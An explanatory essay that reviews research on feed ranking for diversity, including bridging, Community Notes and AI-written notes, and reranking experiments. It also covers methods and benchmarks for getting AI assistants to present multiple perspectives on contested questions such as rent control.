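| Post | Relevance | Similarity to the first post | Value in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rent caps stop developers building" | 0.90 | | Already chosen |
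| "Rent caps make housing scarcer" | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| "Permits cost more than the bricks" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.360 |

The post about permits comes second, although it would be last by relevance alone. If λ were above about 0.74, the second post about supply would rank above it.

The result depends on what counts as similar. *CAViaR* gives a mix of sports, news and entertainment videos as an example of a diverse feed. By that standard, a football clip, a recipe and a post against rent control make a varied feed, even if the reader never sees a post in favour. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) applied the same formula to opinion articles on a single topic and measured how differently the articles framed it. Comparing embeddings would be simpler but risky here, since posts for and against rent control might count as near duplicates.

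The formula also doesn't distinguish neglected arguments from false ones. A post blaming the housing shortage on a secret society would avoid the penalty because it would be unlike anything else in the feed, so the relevance score or a separate filter has to keep it out.

### Rewarding approval from both camps

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to groups who usually disagree with each other. Without this, a varied feed can still consist of posts that please one group and anger another. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, notes that designers can either define the groups in advance or let software infer them from people's past ratings.

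The table compares three posts shown to a hypothetical audience of 80 people who support rent control and 20 who oppose it. Each post has three scores: its average approval, the geometric mean of the two camps' approval rates (the square root of their product), and the lower of the two rates.

| Post | Approval among the 80 | Approval among the 20 | Average | Geometric mean | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
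| Mocks landlords | 90% | 10% | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Explains how a rent cap works | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Describes one tenant's eviction | 90% | 50% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The jeer has a higher average approval than the explanation because the larger camp supplies most of the votes, but it scores much lower on both bridging measures. Those two measures give different results for the eviction story because strong approval in one camp can make up for some reluctance in the other under the geometric mean, but not under the lower of the two camps' approval rates.

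Ranking by average approval can shut out a large share of an audience. *Proportional Rankings* (2016) describes an example with 300 options where half the people approve of none of the top 100.

### How Community Notes separates helpfulness from partisanship

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes, which decides which volunteers' corrections appear under posts on X. It doesn't ask anyone's party. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the original design, which they developed at Twitter. Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and a model learns to predict these ratings:

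predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

In this equation, μ is raters' overall tendency to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The term fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, fₙ is the note's slant, and their product is positive when the two match. The term iₙ is the note's general helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. Only iₙ counts towards publication, and in the original design it had to reach 0.40.

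Suppose μ is 0.25, every rater has a leniency of 0, and viewpoints are +1 for supporters of rent control and −1 for opponents. One note has a general helpfulness of 0.20 and a slant of 0.45, so the model predicts ratings of 0.90 from supporters and 0 from opponents. Another note has a general helpfulness of 0.45 and no slant, so the model predicts a rating of 0.70 from everyone. Among the 80 supporters and 20 opponents, the slanted note has the higher average predicted rating, 0.72 to 0.70, but only the unslanted note passes the threshold.

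If only supporters rate a note, they might like it because it is good or because it suits their views. The model is designed to favor the partisan explanation. Fitting the equation involves a penalty for large values, and the penalty on general helpfulness is five times the one on viewpoint and slant. A note therefore needs approval from people with different viewpoints to get a high score.

In a survey experiment on Twitter, people who saw notes chosen this way were about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw the post alone. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In a separate test on the live platform, notes reduced likes and reposts by 25% to 34%.

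Requiring agreement also leaves most disputes without a visible note. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites findings that 91% of posts with a proposed note never show one, and that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, another rule holds back notes whose early support comes mainly from one side, even when most of their ratings are positive. These notes can still appear if raters from the other side later approve of them.

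### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that propose notes, while human volunteers still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in about a year. They run the programme and built its most productive AI writer, which uses two versions of Grok and wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed in June 2026. X finds posts for AI writers partly by looking for people who ask Grok whether a post is true, so asking Grok can now lead to a note as well as a reply.

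*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) is the first field evaluation of such a writer. From November 2025 to January 2026, the system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, using Grok for research and GPT-5-mini for writing. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters praised the AI notes more often for their sources and neutral language. The complaint that most distinguished the AI notes from the human ones was that a note wasn't needed. Raters made this complaint in 37% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. The AI often took jokes, satire and opinions literally and corrected them.

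X displayed 13% of these AI notes and 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute the gap to timing, because their system received posts only after enough users had flagged them, and late notes collect fewer ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. Across the whole programme, the R Street Institute found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones between September 2025 and March 2026. However, the AI and human notes in that comparison were on different posts, and AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged.

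AI notes have a mixed effect on diversity. They reach posts that people leave alone. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a visible note had no proposed note from a human. But Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* points out that a programme meant to "broaden the range of voices" now relies on a handful of automated accounts. These accounts may also draw on a narrower set of sources. In Li and Bakker's data, 7.7% of AI notes cited Reuters, compared with 1.6% of human notes, while human writers cited posts on X far more often. This may well make the AI notes more reliable, but a mistake or omission at a major news agency could then appear in many notes.

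The largest AI writer also learns from past ratings, discards drafts that volunteers seem unlikely to approve, and deletes notes that are doing poorly. This saves volunteers' time, since its notes received only 22% of all ratings, but it could also steer the system away from disputes where agreement is hard to reach. There is little sign of that in politics so far. The R Street Institute found that 15.8% of AI notes on politics appeared, compared with 5.7% of human ones.

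In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions from the first three months. Feedback made the notes more helpful, especially when someone challenged a draft's main claim. Grok usually did not act on suggestions that were subjective judgements about policy. But X displayed collaborative notes less often than notes written by humans or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

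Community Notes is a narrow kind of bridging. It adds a correction that both sides can accept, but it doesn't change the order of the feed. Notes also rarely explain why people disagree about an issue such as rent control.

### Letting users choose the ranking

A platform can let its users decide what a good mix is. On the social network Bluesky, people can subscribe to feeds that other users and organisations have built, and switch between them. The builder's software supplies an ordered list of posts, which the app displays. One feed might be chronological, another cover only local politics, and a third use a bridging formula.

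A browser extension can rerank the posts a platform sends, even if the platform doesn't offer reranking itself. As *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains, the extension intercepts posts before they appear, has a model rescore them, and shows them in the new order. It works only in a browser and has no access to posts the platform considered but didn't send. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a system in which language models classify posts so that users can rerank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

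Letting users control their feeds respects their wishes, but they may not want variety. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* also tested a feed that ranked posts by whether its 806 participants said they wanted to see them. This feed had fewer angry and hostile posts, but it could reinforce echo chambers. Many people also never change a default. In the 2023 experiment on X, about three quarters of active users were on the default ranked feed. Feeds that users choose will therefore probably most help people who already want something different, and the default will matter more for everyone else.

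### Trying new rankings on real feeds

Browser extensions have also let researchers test rankings without a platform's permission. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

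After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it added more of them. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), gives the detailed results. Participants rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

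| Experiment | Change in hostile posts seen | Change in warmth towards the other party | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | −91% | +2.1 degrees | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts (529 people) | +23% | −2.5 degrees | −4.8 to −0.2 |

These shifts are about as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The ranges are wide and nearly include zero, but the two experiments had opposite results, which makes chance a less likely explanation. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry and sad while scrolling, but not in a survey after the week ended. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the lead researchers, told Northeastern Global News, in *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, that the team was concerned about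 censorship, so it didn't remove any posts.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a larger and much longer experiment. It tested five rankings, three chosen through a competition among researchers and two of the team's own. The team randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of these rankings or to a control group. An extension changed people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The table shows the effect of each ranking on an index of affective polarisation, in standard deviations.

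| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
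| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' average supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

Together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. The effect is tiny and could be a fluke, since the researchers tested ten main outcomes. It is more believable because the estimates for all five rankings showed a reduction, and the experiment on X had a similar result.

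Diverse Approval is the closest of the five rankings to the bridging formula, and it had no clear effect. That doesn't show that bridging fails, because the differences between rankings were small and the ranking relied on a language model's estimates of what each party would approve of. But the two successful rankings suggest that hiding provocative posts or adding good reporting may work at least as well as searching for common ground.

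The new rankings had no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy between the parties or knowledge of the news. The lack of effect on news knowledge is surprising for Add News, which filled up to 15% of a feed with reporting. If people didn't learn more about current events, they probably didn't learn many new arguments either.

Both experiments probably understate what a platform could achieve. The extensions didn't affect phones, where people do most of their scrolling. And when only a few thousand people have a different feed, nobody has a reason to write for it. Stray and colleagues expect that politicians and other prominent users would post more constructively if a whole platform rewarded it. That is plausible, but these users might also learn to imitate whatever the classifier scores highly.

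### Can opposing views make people dig in?

The usual argument against more varied feeds comes from an experiment that Christopher Bail and colleagues published in 2018. They paid American Twitter users to follow, for a month, a bot that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans who followed it became more conservative, while Democrats moved slightly to the left, though not by a statistically significant amount. Wojcik and colleagues say this finding partly inspired bridging, which looks for points of agreement instead of simply showing people their opponents' views.

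Later tests have mostly not found such a backlash. In a 2021 study by Ro'ee Levy, which Stray and colleagues discuss, Facebook users who were asked to subscribe to news outlets from the other side became slightly less hostile to that side, by about one degree on the thermometer. When Meta reduced like-minded content in people's feeds in 2020, their attitudes didn't measurably change. None of the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge appeared to increase polarisation over several months.

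The kind of opposing view people saw may explain much of the difference in results. Bail's bot relayed political leaders and advocates, who often write to rally their own side, whereas Levy's participants received ordinary news reports. A supporter of rent control might learn something from a landlord's accounts but only get angrier at a senator's slogan about socialism. Bail and colleagues also measured how liberal or conservative people's positions were, while the later experiments mostly measured dislike of the other party, so they don't directly contradict the 2018 result. A feed that aims for variety should still avoid choosing the other camp's most popular posts, which may be its most combative.

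### What bridging leaves out

Bridging can also suppress views that matter a great deal to one group. Suppose all 20 opponents of rent control approve of a post about small landlords going bankrupt, but only 5% of the 80 supporters do. The geometric mean of the two approval rates is 0.22, far below the neutral explanation's 0.60. A post saying that everyone deserves a decent home might score 0.90 and tell readers nothing. A feed ranked entirely by this formula could end up friendly, bland and less diverse than before.

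*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) proves that the problem can be severe. In its example, each group has one post that all its members approve of and nobody outside the group likes. Bridging gives each of these posts a score of zero. Every place in the feed goes instead to a set of posts that only one person in each group likes.

One remedy is to reserve space in proportion to each group's size. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) describes one such procedure. With 100 people and ten places, each place would represent ten people. The software chooses the post with the most approval, sets aside ten of the people who approved of it, and repeats this with those who remain. If 80 of the people were supporters and 20 were opponents, and each camp approved only of its own posts, the supporters would get eight places and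 the opponents two.

The order still matters because many readers stop after a few posts. In this example, both of the opponents' posts would fall in the last four places. *Proportional Rankings* addresses this by requiring the top of the list to be proportional too, so the first five posts would include one from the opponents.

Penalising repetition and reserving places for minorities both work against homogenisation. Bridging is better suited to reducing hostility between groups that rarely hear each other, and it could make homogenisation worse. A platform could combine these methods, for example by using bridging to choose the most constructive posts within each line of argument and penalising repetition to keep several lines of argument in the feed. None of the five rankings tested in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used that combination.

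### Would platforms lose engagement?

Platforms earn money from attention, so they may reject any ranking that drives people away. The experiments give them little reason to expect a large drop in use. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X or in the rates of liking and reposting. But their study included 1,256 people and lasted one week, so it could easily have missed a small drop that would matter to a company.

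The larger experiment did find small changes in time spent. Across the five rankings, people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. This fits a warning from Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, quoted in Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*, that what holds for one platform may not hold for another. The increase on X also suggests that its own ranking in 2024 didn't keep people on the platform as long as it could have.

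People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both inserted posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow, and news is often unpleasant to read. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation by nearly as much as Add News, without a significant decline in people's experience. Diverse Approval was the only ranking that reduced the time people spent on X.

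## How can an assistant present more than one perspective?

An assistant can include several reasonable views in one answer, argue from a perspective the user chooses, or vary its answers to match the spread of opinion in a population. On a benchmark for the first approach, the average model's answer satisfied about 39% of the groups that disagreed on a question. The figure rose to 69% when each group was judged on the answer it liked best from eight models. Other methods produce more varied text, but researchers have rarely asked people who hold the views whether they feel better represented.

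Suppose a reader tags an assistant under a post and asks, "Should our city cap rents?" The assistant can retrieve studies and polls, but these can't settle how much a tenant's security matters compared with a newcomer's chance of finding a flat.

### Three aims

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of pluralism a designer might want in an assistant's answers. Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a particular perspective, such as that of a value, a school of thought or a group. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in some population would. The percentages in the table are invented.

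| Aim | The assistant's answer | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | "Some residents want a cap on every home, so that tenants can stay. Some would exempt new buildings. Others oppose any cap and would make permits cheaper instead." | Do people in each camp find their view in the answer? |
| Steerable, for a user who wants the case that puts tenants' security first | "The city should cap rents, because losing a home costs a family more than a cap costs a landlord." | Does the argument follow faithfully from that priority? |
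| Distributional, in a city where 45% want a full cap, 30% a cap with exemptions and 25% no cap | "Yes" to 45 users in 100, "yes, with exemptions" to 30, and "no" to 25 | Do the shares match a survey? |

The Overton answer suits a public reply, since readers on all sides will see it. A steerable answer is more useful to someone who wants to understand an opponent or prepare a speech. A distributional answer would be odd as advice, because each user would get one opinion chosen at random. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this approach mainly for modelling a population, for example to try out a survey. An assistant with good polling data could report the three percentages instead.

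Designers also have to decide whose views count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows how a model could match a population's overall opinion exactly and still misrepresent every group in it. Suppose half of Maria's city rents and half owns, and 80% of renters but only 20% of owners want a cap. A model that put support at 20% among renters and 80% among owners would still get the overall figure of 50% right.

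Wu and Bodhwani also sorted 29 studies by aim and population, counting some more than once. Of the 38 resulting entries, 18 concern distributions, 16 concern steering and only four concern the range of views, the aim that best fits a public reply.

### How many camps feel represented?

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the range of views in models' answers by asking people whether the answers included their own view. They recruited 1,208 Americans and chose 60 questions, 15 about politics and 45 about everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each participant took three questions. For each, they wrote a short answer, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' responses represented their perspective, and voted on other participants' answers.

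Software then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as a viewpoint. A response covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4. A model's score is its average coverage over all the questions:

coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found

Weighted coverage counts each viewpoint in proportion to the share of participants who hold it. On gun control, for example, the software found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, so its unweighted coverage was 0.33. About two thirds of participants held one of those two views, so its weighted coverage was 0.66. The other seven models covered none.

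| Responses | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, the best model overall | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B, the worst model overall | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Best rating from any of the eight models | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Imaginary answer that covers only the largest group | 0.17 | 0.52 |

The last row shows that an answer written only for the largest group would beat the average model on the weighted measure, so models often failed to satisfy even the people who hold the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups may disagree about how well an answer represents them, which makes a high average harder to reach. An answer that gives each view only half a sentence might also leave everyone dissatisfied.

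A perfect score is probably unrealistic. About 60 people answered each question, and the software grouped them by 19 viewpoints on the question about firing government workers, so some viewpoints must have had very few supporters. Many of the viewpoints also overlap, since people approved of 49% of the statements they saw from other groups.

The eight models date from early 2025 or before. For three later ones, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions. Grok 4 (0.35) and GPT-5.1 (0.33) came close to o4-mini (0.36), the best of the older models on those questions, but Gemini 3 Pro came last with 0.19, so newer models were not consistently better. These predictions are imperfect, and had overrated one of the older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 0.10.

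A model can also seem neutral without representing many people. For example, "Cities should weigh many factors before capping rents" favours no side, but it doesn't express anyone's position on rent caps either. Across seven of the models, those that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted to readers in a separate study. The correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41, which could easily be chance with only seven models.

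### Drawing out more views

An assistant could run a separate search for each camp, such as tenants' groups, builders and housing economists, and use some documents from each. Ordinary retrieval already makes answers more varied, and deliberately varied searches might help more. Even with a balanced collection of sources, the assistant would have to search beyond the user's wording, because people may still ask one-sided questions, as they did in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues.

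Verbalized Sampling, a 2025 method, changes only the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model writes several answers at once with a probability for each, and software then picks among them according to those probabilities. This is meant to counteract typicality bias, the preference for familiar text that models pick up from human raters. For example, a model asked for the main argument about rent caps might mention housing supply nearly every time. If users ask for five arguments with probabilities, it might assign 0.40 to housing supply, 0.30 to tenants' security, 0.15 to the upkeep of old buildings, 0.10 to permit costs and 0.05 to fairness to newcomers. About one user in ten would then see the argument about permits. The assistant could also show every user all five arguments.

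Verbalized Sampling's developers reported up to about twice the usual diversity in creative writing, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for many answers worked about as well or better. When GPT-4o could give up to 20 answers to simple questions, the plain request produced 67% of the possible answers and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt produced 56%.

The probabilities don't measure public support, either. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* that models were poor at ranking opinions by popularity. In *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark based on Reddit discussions and debates from the site Kialo, models overestimated the number of viewpoints and misread concessions. A list of five arguments about rent caps might therefore contain the same one twice. A model might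 also take "caps do protect tenants, but we need more homes" as support for a cap.

### Training on disagreement and combining models

Developers could also change how they train assistants. Standard methods favour the answer with the highest average rating and treat disagreement between raters as noise. As in a feed ranked by average approval, this can reward an answer that pleases the larger group even if it annoys the smaller one. A method called MaxMin-RLHF is instead designed to raise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. But a small group could then in effect veto an answer that nearly everyone else finds helpful.

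*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes two methods for making an assistant's answers steerable. Personalised reward models learn a particular user's preferences instead of the average across all users. Group preference optimisation adapts a model to a group using very little information about that group.

Another option is to combine several models. In Modular Pluralism, a general model works with smaller ones, each trained on text from a different community. Each small model would comment on the question about rent caps, and the general model would turn the comments into one reply. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to give several perspectives, which should take less computing power to run.

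Combining models could help considerably, judging by the benchmark, in which 69% of the groups were satisfied with an answer from at least one of the eight models. The models' answers therefore differed in ways that mattered to people, even though their wording was similar in other studies. But a reader would have to see all eight answers to benefit fully, and a summary might lose whatever had satisfied each group. The 69% is also an overestimate, because it uses the highest of eight noisy ratings for each group.

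There is little evidence that any of these training methods makes people feel represented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that nobody had directly tested MaxMin-RLHF for this. Modular Pluralism's developers did test their method, but mainly by checking whether answers reflected a fixed list of values or by asking which of two answers seemed more pluralistic.

### Drafting a statement that a group can share

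An assistant can also look for a statement that people with different opinions would all endorse. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in 2024. If five residents of Maria's city used it to discuss rent caps, it would work roughly like this:

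1. Each resident writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements from the opinions.
3. Another model predicts how each resident would rank the drafts.
4. Software compares the drafts in pairs, using the predicted rankings as votes, and picks a winner.
5. The residents read the winning statement and criticise it.
6. The language model writes new drafts that respond to the criticisms, and the software holds another simulated vote.

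The final statement might be "The city should protect current tenants from sudden rises, but a cap should exempt new buildings."

The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the process, and a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population gave similar results.

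The vote itself does little to protect minorities, because a draft that four of the five residents would rank first wins however much the fifth dislikes it. Any protection has to come from the drafting and the criticisms. Tessler and colleagues analysed the texts and found that successful statements incorporated dissenters' points while respecting the majority's position. In earlier work, published in 2022, several of the same researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the drafting, and those members were more likely to reject the result.

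Even so, people can endorse a statement that leaves out their reasons. A resident who complains about the cost of permits might accept the group statement "the city should make building easier", but readers wouldn't learn about the permits. A platform could preserve these reasons by publishing the original opinions and remaining objections next to the statement. The system also doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

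Agreement is therefore an incomplete measure of success. Bakker later helped create the benchmark of viewpoints, which measures whether people feel represented instead of whether they agree. Hewitt and colleagues propose judging an assistant by whether it shifts opinions the way deliberative polls do, because people can accept a process as fair without agreeing on where opinion should move. They advise against training assistants to match these shifts, since an assistant could produce the same shifts by very different means.

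### What companies test and promise

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of opposing requests. One pair might ask for an essay in favour of rent control and another against it. A Claude model judged whether the two replies were equally helpful and well argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic released the test so others could run it.

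The models acknowledged opposing arguments much less often, Opus 4.1 in 46% of its replies and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. A model can score well on even-handedness by writing an equally good one-sided essay for each camp. If supporters and opponents of rent control each asked only for an essay defending their own view, an even-handed assistant could still show each group only the arguments it already favors.

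OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded in ways that ranged from neutral to heavily slanted. It checked the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than earlier ones, and that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The second figure includes responses about subjects like recipes and code, so it is a poor measure of bias in answers about politics.

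OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. The October 2026 version, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five core values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. On rent caps, this value seems to favour giving each side's reasons over giving a verdict. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the new version is similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on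 difficult cases.

xAI began publishing instructions for Grok in May 2025. Versions from that year told Grok to search for sources representing all parties when a question was controversial, to assume that opinions in the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. The instruction about sources should broaden an answer on rent caps. The others might tilt it, much as the phrase "challenging mainstream narratives" tilted Grok's explanations of posts about abortion.

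### Separating settled facts from disputed values

Presenting several views can mislead people when one view is wrong. This is called false balance, as when a television debate gives equal time to a climate scientist and someone who denies climate change. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that an assistant could state how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that language models struggle to do this.

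They also distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds accept it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population agrees with it. But popularity is a poor test for factual claims. For example, the claim that vaccines cause autism isn't reasonable just because many people believe it. The benchmark has a similar weakness, because it can reward a model for covering whatever views the benchmark's participants hold.

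Under a better rule, the assistant would use evidence to decide which factual claims to present as true, and public support to decide which values to include. It would split a question into parts and consider whether people who agreed on all the evidence would still disagree about each one. If they would, that part is about values, and the assistant should give the main positions without saying which is right. If they would agree, the part is about facts, and the assistant should give the best-supported conclusion and its uncertainty, even if that disappoints one side.

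Maria's claim that rent control makes housing scarcer is a hard case because it mixes findings, forecasts and values. *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2019) examines San Francisco's 1994 extension of rent control to more buildings. Affected landlords reduced their supply of rental housing by 15%, for instance by selling to owner-occupiers, but affected tenants became more likely to stay in their homes. An assistant should report both findings rather than offset the first with a vague "others disagree".

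Whether the same would happen in Maria's city is also a factual question, but a much less certain one. Her city might exempt new buildings or prevent landlords from converting flats. Whether fewer rental homes would be an acceptable price for letting tenants stay is a question of values. The reply to the question in the thread could therefore be:

"When San Francisco extended rent control, tenants stayed longer but landlords offered fewer homes for rent. The effect here would depend on the rules, especially for new buildings and conversions. People who put current tenants first tend to favour a cap, while those who put newcomers first tend to oppose one. Others want a limited cap and cheaper permits."

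The rule still leaves room for judgement. How much evidence is enough depends partly on which mistake would be worse, so someone who fears evictions may accept weaker evidence for a cap than someone who fears a shortage. The assistant also has to choose which studies to mention and which finding to put first. But readers can challenge those choices more easily when the answer separates evidence from values.

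### Long answers and chosen perspectives

Answers that cover more views tend to be longer, and many readers will stop early. If a reply listed six positions and 30% of the remaining readers left after each one, only 17% would reach the sixth. In private conversations, an assistant could vary the order so that the same position doesn't always come last. In a public thread, everyone sees the same reply, so the assistant would do better to start with a sentence on the main disagreement and leave the details for follow-up questions. Many people who get news from chatbots already ask follow-up questions.

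With steerable answers, someone who always asks for the same perspective may hear no other. Something the user only mentioned might also steer the answer. Mundada and colleagues split the comments in about 1,200 Reddit threads into separate claims and checked how many of those claims models' answers covered. The answers covered fewer perspectives once a user had revealed a belief. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and don't represent the public, but this matters less when comparing a model's answers with and without the user's belief.

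Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as separate from pluralism, because a system that can predict one person's preferences may not represent disagreement among many people. The distinction is becoming more important as assistants remember more about their users. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's new Model Spec has a section on how models should use past conversations and memories to understand people's preferences.

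An assistant could use such information to adapt its explanations without changing which positions it covers. If it knew that Maria rents her home and has read about the vote, it could skip the basics and explain how each proposal would affect her lease. It shouldn't leave out the case for a cap just because she once posted against one. If she asked for only the case against a cap, it could provide that case, label it as one side's argument and add the best objection in a sentence. If she posted a screenshot, the label would also help keep other people from mistaking the argument for the assistant's own view.

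## Should platforms be required to protect diversity of perspectives?

The case for requiring platforms to open their systems to auditors and researchers is stronger than the case for requiring them to show a particular mix of views. Philosophers disagree about how much diversity is desirable, and different theories of democracy imply different mixes. European law already requires the largest platforms to assess risks to civic discourse, which arguably include slanted AI text, but it sets no standard of balance. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably block most laws that tried to set one.

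### The case for converging on expert opinion

In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (2026), the essay behind the Financial Times analysis, the philosopher Dan Williams makes the best-known case for welcoming assistants' influence. He argues that social media shifted influence from experts to popular opinion, including conspiracy theories and quack science, and that chatbots are shifting it back. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper (2026) quotes his argument that AI companies have a commercial reason to avoid partisan or false answers, because they hope to sell expert-level intelligence to everyone.

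According to Hvylya, Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago. These bureaus would have gathered facts scientifically and explained them to citizens and policymakers. A chatbot can also respond to each person's doubts, which no bureau could have done for millions of people.

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews gives an example from X. After an immigration agent shot Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok answered that she had not, which displeased many conservatives in the thread. Matthews says other companies' models gave similar answers, and he expects assistants to bring people's sense of reality closer together.

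Hvylya reports that Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own use of chatbots. The evidence so far is mixed. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, ordinary conversations with assistants did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. When Convovo forced Grok and GPT to pick candidates, they chose ones from opposite parties.

The argument is strongest for factual questions with good evidence, such as what a video shows. Housing economists have no special authority on questions of value, such as whether current tenants should take priority over newcomers, so an assistant gains none by repeating their views.

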